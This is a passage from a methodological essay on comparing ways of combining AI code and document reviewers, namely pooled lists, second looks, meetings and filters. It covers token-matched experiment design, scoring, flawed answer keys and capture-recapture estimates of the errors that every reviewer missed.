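| The meeting loses more errors | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 31% |
| The pool catches fewer ordinary errors | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 8% |

The last row is realistic for some code reviews. According to *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best AI reviewers catch about a third of known defects. Critics that find fewer ordinary errors on their own can lose fewer of them by meeting.

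HiddenBench gives some idea of g, because its tasks are nearly impossible without combining facts. Its scores ranged from almost zero to almost 100 percent depending on the procedure, so an assumed value for g means little without a description of how the critics will talk. Losses also vary widely, from a few percent to about a third of the pool in the human experiments.

s depends on which parts of the program each critic reads. If every critic reads the whole program, each can see both the metres and the feet, and s is close to zero. One critic may still miss the mismatch, but another might catch it alone, as with any ordinary error. In the Maryland experiment, everyone read the whole document, which may be why the search for faults that only meetings find turned up so few. If each critic reads a different file, finding any mismatch between files requires information from more than one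 critic.

Giving the critics a second round of solitary work raises the threshold for s. If that round would lift the pool's catch rate from 60 to 66 percent, the meeting trails by 12 points on ordinary errors instead of 6, and s must exceed 23 percent. Saving the critics' first lists lowers the threshold. If the final report includes everything on those lists, l is zero, and any error found by joining facts puts the report ahead of the first-round pool. But the report also keeps the pool's false alarms.

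### Giving one critic everything

The simplest alternative is to give every critic all the evidence. A critic that reads both the function and the code that uses it can notice the different units without talking to another critic. Several critics can each do this separately, and their pooled critiques will then cover both ordinary errors and mismatches.

A model can fail to use information it has been given. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, a model had to look up one entry in a table of 1,024. It was right in 22 of 25 cases when it received the whole table, and in all 25 when it received only the entry it needed. When it was allowed to reason for longer, it also got all 25 right from the whole table. A critic reading a large program may likewise need more reasoning rather than help from other critics.

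Splitting the evidence can also be useful in itself. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes InfoDelphi, in which each agent reads partly different material before the agents discuss a forecast. Its Brier score, an error measure where lower is better, was 0.165, compared with 0.182 when all the agents read the same material. InfoDelphi also required about 20 percent less reading than an ordinary debate. But agents with different material scored 0.170 without any discussion, so most of the improvement came from the split. This doesn't show that a pool could find the error in the units, because forecasts can be averaged and the two halves of a mismatch can't.

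### Sending observations to one reader

If no critic can read everything, each can send its observations to a single reader. This differs from pooling findings, because an observation such as "this function returns metres" isn't an error. The critics would have to list facts such as units, formats and assumptions, even when nothing looks wrong. Parnas and Weiss's questionnaires drew out this sort of information by asking reviewers to name the assumptions behind a function.

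The reader doesn't need to talk to the critics if their lists contain the right facts, but choosing those facts is hard. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) tested ways to shorten a discussion for a model that made the final decision. Keeping the facts that seemed most relevant worked well on average, but it did badly on the classic hidden profile, because the facts that favour the wrong option are relevant too. Keeping the facts that the fewest agents had mentioned was no better on average than choosing at random.

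The reader also gave extra weight to facts labelled as coming from many agents. On the classic hidden profile, removing or shuffling those labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. A reader looking for mismatches may therefore do better without knowing how many critics reported each fact. When Imel and colleagues let agents talk naturally, a full transcript led to worse decisions than no notes. It would therefore be safer to collect the critics' observations before they talk.

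### When the critics have to talk

Three limits can stop one critic from reading everything. The work may be too long for a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. For this reason, *Silo-Bench (2026)* tests teams of agents on data divided between them, and their performance collapses as the tasks get more complex and the teams get larger. Critics may also have different tools. For example, one may be able to run a program on a particular machine while another can search records of past failures. Finally, access rules may let one critic read patients' records and another read only the software that processes them.

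Critics don't need to meet to overcome these limits if they can send short lists of facts to one reader. The case for talking is strongest when a critic can't know which fact matters until somebody asks. Suppose one critic has a table of 1,024 yes-or-no settings and another knows which setting the program uses. The first critic has to send all 1,024 answers, at one bit each, unless somebody asks about that setting, which takes 10 bits for the question and one for the answer.

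Chu and Shen tested this with tables of 16 and 64 entries and a tight limit on message length. When the agent with the table received a question first, the team was right in all 100 cases. When that agent had to send its message without knowing the question, the team was right in 74. The advantage disappeared when a program compressed the table enough to fit in one message, or when everyone knew the question from the start.

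Letting critics ask each other questions helps only if they do so. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse with this method than with a single message. Neither critic in the aircraft example has any reason to suspect the units, so an open discussion would probably help them less than a rule that every critic must ask for the units of each number it receives from code it hasn't read.

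## How to measure the difference

No experiment described so far compared a pool, a second look, a meeting and a filter that all began with the same findings. McCarthy and colleagues had to give each team a new document for each method, because people who have searched or discussed a document can't forget what they learned. With language models, an experimenter can save what each critic wrote after its first reading and start each method from a copy.

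### Four arms from one first round

The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose the documents, the critics and the smallest difference that would change anyone's decision.
2. Have each critic search each document alone. The prompt asks for every finding, not just the important ones, and doesn't mention other critics. Save the lists.
3. Continue from the saved lists in four separate arms, shown in the table.
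4. Give the last three arms the same number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.
5. Split every report into single findings in a common format, so that judges can score them without knowing which arm they came from.

| Arm | What happens after the first round | What the final report contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool | Nothing | All first-round findings, merged |
| Second look | Each critic rereads the document and sees only its own list | All findings from both rounds, merged |
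| Meeting | The critics read and answer one another's findings | The critics' joint report |
| Filter | One critic that took no part in the search judges the merged list | The findings that it keeps |

Without the fourth step, a meeting could look good just because it used more computing power. In *PROBE* (2026), Paina, Müller and colleagues had models search whole software projects for bugs. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from low to extra high increased the share of known bugs it found from 5.3 to 17.3 percent and the cost from $8 to $131. More elaborate systems can also waste tokens. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), a simple code reviewer did as well as or better than a system with several agents, using far fewer tokens.

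The easiest way to match the arms is to run the meeting first, count the tokens it uses on each document, and give the other two arms the same allowance. The count should include what critics read as well as what they write. It also helps to report the price, because two arms with equal token counts can cost quite different amounts. In Yang and colleagues' code review tests, Claude Opus 5 read about 2.4 million tokens per task on bugs that human reviewers had caught, but 2.3 million of them came from a cache of text it had already processed, which providers usually charge less for.

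### Separating discussion from extra time

Let P, S and M be the average number of true errors per document in the reports from the pool, the second look and the meeting. The meeting's advantage over the pool then has two parts:

M − P = (S − P) + (M − S)

The first part, S − P, is the second-look effect, which is what the critics gain by spending more time on the document. The second part, M − S, is the effect of interaction.

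Suppose the pool averages 6.0 true errors per document, the second look 6.9 and the meeting 6.3. The meeting finds 0.3 more errors than the pool, but the same critics would have found 0.9 more by working alone for longer. The effect of interaction is therefore 6.3 − 6.9 = −0.6 errors per document.

Gains and losses show where the −0.6 comes from. If G is the average number of meeting gains and L the average number of losses, then M = P + G − L, and

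M − S = G − (S − P) − L

Suppose the meeting gained 1.1 errors per document and lost 0.8. The discussion then uncovered slightly more new errors than the second look did (1.1 against 0.9), and the meeting fell behind only because it dropped errors the critics had already found. Adding the saved first-round lists to the joint report would bring the total to 7.1, more than in any of the three arms. The experimenter can calculate this without another run, but the combined report would also include the pool's false alarms.

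Meetings can also remove false alarms, and the filter arm tests whether a single critic does this better. If a meeting removes half of the false alarms, a single critic with the same token allowance might remove just as many and discard fewer true errors. We can then use the earlier rule for weighing false alarms to choose between them. If I had money for a fifth arm, I would split the allowance between a second look and a filter, because that combination is probably a meeting's strongest competitor.

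### Scoring the reports

To count errors, a judge must first decide which findings describe the same error. Paina and colleagues count two findings as one bug if repairing the root cause of either would also repair the other. A program first discards pairs with little in common, using measures such as shared lines of code and similar wording. A language model then judges the remaining pairs. On 307 findings with 67 expert-confirmed matches, the model found 97.6 percent of the matches on average, and 98.8 percent of the matches it reported were correct. The procedure costs $5 to $8 per 1,000 findings.

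The matching rule has to be the same in every arm, because matching mistakes can favour one of them. If duplicates remain in the pool, its count is too high and the meeting looks worse than it was. If the joint report rewords a finding and the judge doesn't match it to the original, then without an answer key the same error counts once as a loss and once as a gain. The net meeting effect stays correct, but gains and losses both look too large, which is a good reason to make the net effect the main result.

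For each document, the experimenter should record:

- the meeting's gains, losses and net effect
- the false alarms that each arm kept, removed or added
- how many critics had made each first-round finding, and whether it reached the joint report.

The last item tests whether critics give way to a majority. Errors that only one critic found may make up most of the pool, so it is more useful to compare the share of each group that the meeting loses. If a meeting loses 12 of the 40 errors that one critic found and 2 of the 40 that several found, the loss rates are 30 and 5 percent, and the meeting is clearly losing errors found by one critic more often.

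### How many documents

Errors in the same document aren't independent. If a critic misunderstands what a program is for, it may miss six errors for that one reason. Counting those misses as six separate results would make the experiment look more precise than it is.

One solution is to resample by document. If there are 200 documents, a program draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference between two arms. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results gives a confidence interval. Each draw keeps all of a document's results together, and related documents should also stay together. For example, Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, tested models on short programs and grouped each Python problem with its Java translation, since a misleading requirement would affect both.

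The number of documents needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, d, and on s, the standard deviation of the difference between two arms from one document to the next. For an 80 percent chance of detecting d, with the usual 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

To detect a difference of 0.3 errors per document when s is 1.5, an experimenter needs 7.84 × 25, or about 196 documents. Detecting a difference of 0.15 would require four times as many. With only 18 documents, about the number of teams in Osaka, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would be one error per document.

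Starting every arm from the same documents and first-round findings keeps s small, because most of the variation in error counts between documents cancels out. Suppose some documents contain many more errors than others, so that the count in any one arm has a standard deviation of 3. If each arm had its own documents, the experiment would need 2 × 7.84 × (3 / 0.3)², or 1,568 documents per arm.

A model's findings also vary from run to run. In Paina and colleagues' tests, only 57 percent of the findings from one GPT-5.6 Luna run appeared in another. Running each arm several times on the same document would average out this variation, but if the number of runs is fixed, it is better to spread them over more documents, because that also averages out the differences between documents.

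A small pilot can give a rough estimate of s and reveal mistakes in the setup. Farrag's pilot, run on 5 percent of the tasks, exposed a wrong function name that had made every program in one benchmark look as if it wouldn't load.

Choosing d in advance also makes the result easier to interpret. Farrag decided beforehand that a five-point rise in false rejections, where a model rejects a correct program, would be large enough to matter. One prompt then raised the rate by 5.4 points, with a confidence interval from 4.0 to 6.7. The whole interval is above zero, so the rise was real, but the interval includes values below five, so the rise may have been too small to matter.

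### Planted errors, natural errors and tests

Planted errors are convenient because the experimenter knows how many there are and what kind. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in research manuscripts, for example by changing a reported speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 times in one place, so that it contradicted the results, or by reversing a statement that the training and test data did not overlap. Errors like these can also be used to test whether critics combine information, because an experimenter can give the two contradictory passages to different critics.

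But planted errors may be too easy to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites an argument that testers find them much more readily than natural ones. If pooled critiques already catch nearly every error, a meeting can add almost nothing, but it can still drop errors that individual critics found. Farrag's six models accepted just 1 percent of the buggy programs, so those programs would leave almost no room to measure meeting gains. Briand and colleagues planted more realistic errors by putting mistakes that developers had actually made back into the documents.

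Natural errors are more realistic still, but nobody has a complete list of them. Paina and colleagues took 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Across the ten models they compared, the best run found 20.8 percent of these bugs, and at most 8.1 percent of any run's findings matched one of them.

Counting the findings that didn't match the list as false alarms would have been a serious mistake. A panel of models tried to demonstrate a sample of these bugs by running the software, and confirmed that 84 percent were real. A person who separately graded some of the findings agreed with the panel 93 percent of the time, excluding cases that either called inconclusive. At the 84 percent rate, if 7 of 100 findings match the list, about 78 of the other 93 are probably real and about 15 are false alarms.

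Maintainers and models also find different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19 percent of the models' findings but 10 percent of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle a supported kind of input made up 8 percent of the models' findings and 18 percent of the maintainers' fixes. A list of past fixes can therefore fairly measure how many of the maintainers' bugs each arm catches, but not how many errors it finds in total.

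Running a test can settle disputes about findings that aren't in the answer key, whether the errors in the key are planted or natural. But an experiment that counts only testable errors may make meetings look safer than they are, because critics probably drop findings more readily when nobody can demonstrate them. Several judges can vote on errors that can't be tested. Yang and colleagues used three models to decide whether a review had identified a known bug, and the majority verdict agreed almost perfectly with human judgement on 40 examples.

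### When the answer key is wrong

Even answer keys that are based on tests can contain many mistakes. In November 2026, Farrag repeated an experiment by Jin and Chen, who had found that models reject more correct programs when the prompt asks them to explain the fault and propose a fix. Six models reviewed programs from public benchmarks, which label each program as correct or buggy.

One benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems, came with test code that defined its checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded passed. That included all 533 entries labelled correct and 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag ran the checks, 26 of the entries labelled correct failed and none of the buggy ones passed. The 533 entries contained only 91 different programs, so one wrong label could count against a model many times. Eight of those programs failed stronger tests, and together they appeared 46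 times in the benchmark.

Farrag removed the programs whose labels disagreed with the strongest available tests and measured how often the models rejected the remaining programs labeled correct. A further search found inputs that made 79 of these programs fail, for instance because a number grew too large for the program to store. Correcting those labels as well gave much lower rejection rates.

| Rejections of correct programs | After the first audit | After the further search |
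| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt asks only for a verdict | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| Prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix | 16.0% | 5.9% |
| Increase, for the same models and programs | 5.4 points | 2.2 points |

About two-thirds of the apparent false-rejection rate came from wrong labels. Many of the apparent false alarms were valid criticism. In one group of 39 newly discovered faulty programs, a model that had rejected the program had named the actual defect in 29 of the 39.

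The wrong labels also exaggerated the difference between the two prompts, and the same could happen in a comparison of meetings and pools. Suppose one critic finds a real error that isn't in the answer key, and the others persuade it to drop the finding. The experimenter would record that the meeting removed a false alarm, when it had lost a real error.

Farrag's correction may have gone slightly too far, because the search for faulty programs concentrated on those that a model had rejected when the prompt asked for a fix. Removing faulty programs from that group lowers the rejection rate for that prompt in particular, and some faulty programs that every model accepted probably still count as correct. An experimenter with four arms can avoid favoring one arm by checking disputed findings from every arm in the same way. Judges should also examine a random sample of passages that no critic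 flagged, to look for errors that every critic missed.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

With natural errors, the overlap between critics' lists gives a rough estimate of how many errors they all missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark and release the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones appear in a second catch. If half of them do, the second catch probably contains about half of the population.

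Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, describes a version that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. Suppose a text contains e errors, and two readers find each error with probabilities p and q. They should find about a = pe and b = qe errors. If they work independently, they should have about c = pqe in common. The unknown probabilities then cancel:

e ≈ a × b / c

If one critic finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 errors. The pool contains 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain unfound. With such small numbers, many statisticians prefer the Chapman estimate, (a + 1) × (b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1, where a and b are the lengths of the two lists and c is the number of errors on both. It gives 19.4 here, and it also works when the lists share no errors.

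Eick and colleagues were the first to apply this method to software inspections, in the early 1990s. Inspectors searched a design separately before their meeting, and the researchers estimated the total number of errors from the overlap between the inspectors' lists. Nobody knew the true number, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said yes, but this is weak evidence because they could not know how many errors none of them had found.

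Briand and colleagues ran a stricter test on eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known errors each. Six to eight professionals at NASA had read each document, working alone. The researchers simulated every possible team of these readers and compared several estimates of the number of errors with the true totals.

| Team size | Typical error of the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Two people | 36 to 52 percent too low, for the three steadiest methods |
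| Three people | 28 to 34 percent too low, for the same methods |
| Four or more people | 5 to 16 percent off, for the best methods |

With two people, the method that rests on the same assumptions as Pólya's formula typically underestimated the number of errors by 45 percent, so a document with 20 errors would appear to contain 11. Briand and colleagues advised against using these methods with fewer than four people. For larger teams, they recommended the jackknife, a formula that allows some errors to be harder to find than others. They also tried scaling up the estimates to correct for past underestimates, but with two or three people the results then varied too much to be useful.

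Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining errors. Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, called the existing estimates "far too unreliable". A review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most studies recommended the jackknife but that the field lacked experience using it in practice.

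### Why shared blind spots lower the estimate

Pólya's formula assumes that one critic's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other critic found it. When some errors are easy for both critics to find and others are hard for both, their lists overlap more than they would by chance. This extra overlap makes the formula underestimate how many errors are left.

Two critics like those in the earlier example each have a 70 percent chance of catching any easy error and a 10 percent chance of catching any hard one. If there are 50 errors of each kind, on average each critic finds 40, 25 of which the other also finds. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 25 = 64 errors in total. The pool already contains 55, so only nine seem to remain, when the real number is 45. If the two critics find exactly the same 40 errors, the estimate is 40, and no errors seem to remain.

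The formula can also give far too high an estimate if critics have different strengths or assignments. Suppose there are three kinds of error, and each of two critics catches 90 percent of a different kind and 15 percent of each of the other two. Each again finds 40 of 100 errors on average, but they have only about ten in common, so the estimate rises to 164.

For AI critics, shared blind spots are probably the bigger danger. Paina and colleagues compared repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna within each type of bug. For the typical type, the share of another run's findings that a run matched was 6.3 times the share of maintainer-fixed bugs that it matched. Under Pólya's formula, a Luna run and the maintainers' fixes would therefore give an estimate of the total number of bugs 6.3 times as high as two Luna runs would. The estimate that uses the maintainers' fixes may be too high, because models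 and maintainers look for different things, but the two estimates can't both be close to the truth.

Using other models doesn't make the lists independent. Other models found 87 percent of the maintainers' bugs that all nine Luna runs had found, but 5 percent of those that no Luna run had found. People may differ more from one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models mostly named the same limitations of research papers as one another, while human experts tended to name different ones.

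Adding more runs improves the estimate only up to a point. The jackknife can allow for errors that critics rarely catch, but no formula based on overlap can estimate how many errors every critic is certain to miss. Paina and colleagues also found that repeated runs behave as if there were a stable core of common findings and an endless supply of rare ones, which leaves no fixed total to estimate.

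False alarms raise the estimate because they lengthen each list but add nothing to the overlap unless two critics make the same mistake. Suppose two of the 12 findings and two of the 10 in the first example were false alarms, none of them shared. The correct estimate would then be 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13 errors, instead of 20. In a simple case from *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), one list is complete and correct and only half of the items on the other are true, so the estimate is exactly twice the real total. Judges should therefore remove false alarms before anyone calculates the overlap. Otherwise false alarms and shared blind spots may partly cancel out, and the estimate could look reasonable by luck.

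Pólya's formula can only be used on lists made before a meeting. Once critics have read one another's findings, the overlap reflects how much they agreed or copied, not how likely each was to find an error alone. If both critics leave a meeting with the same 15 errors, the formula gives a total of 15 × 15 / 15 = 15, which suggests that none remain, however many they missed. A second list from the same critic doesn't work either. If the prompt asks for new errors, the two lists will have none in common, and the formula would divide by zero.
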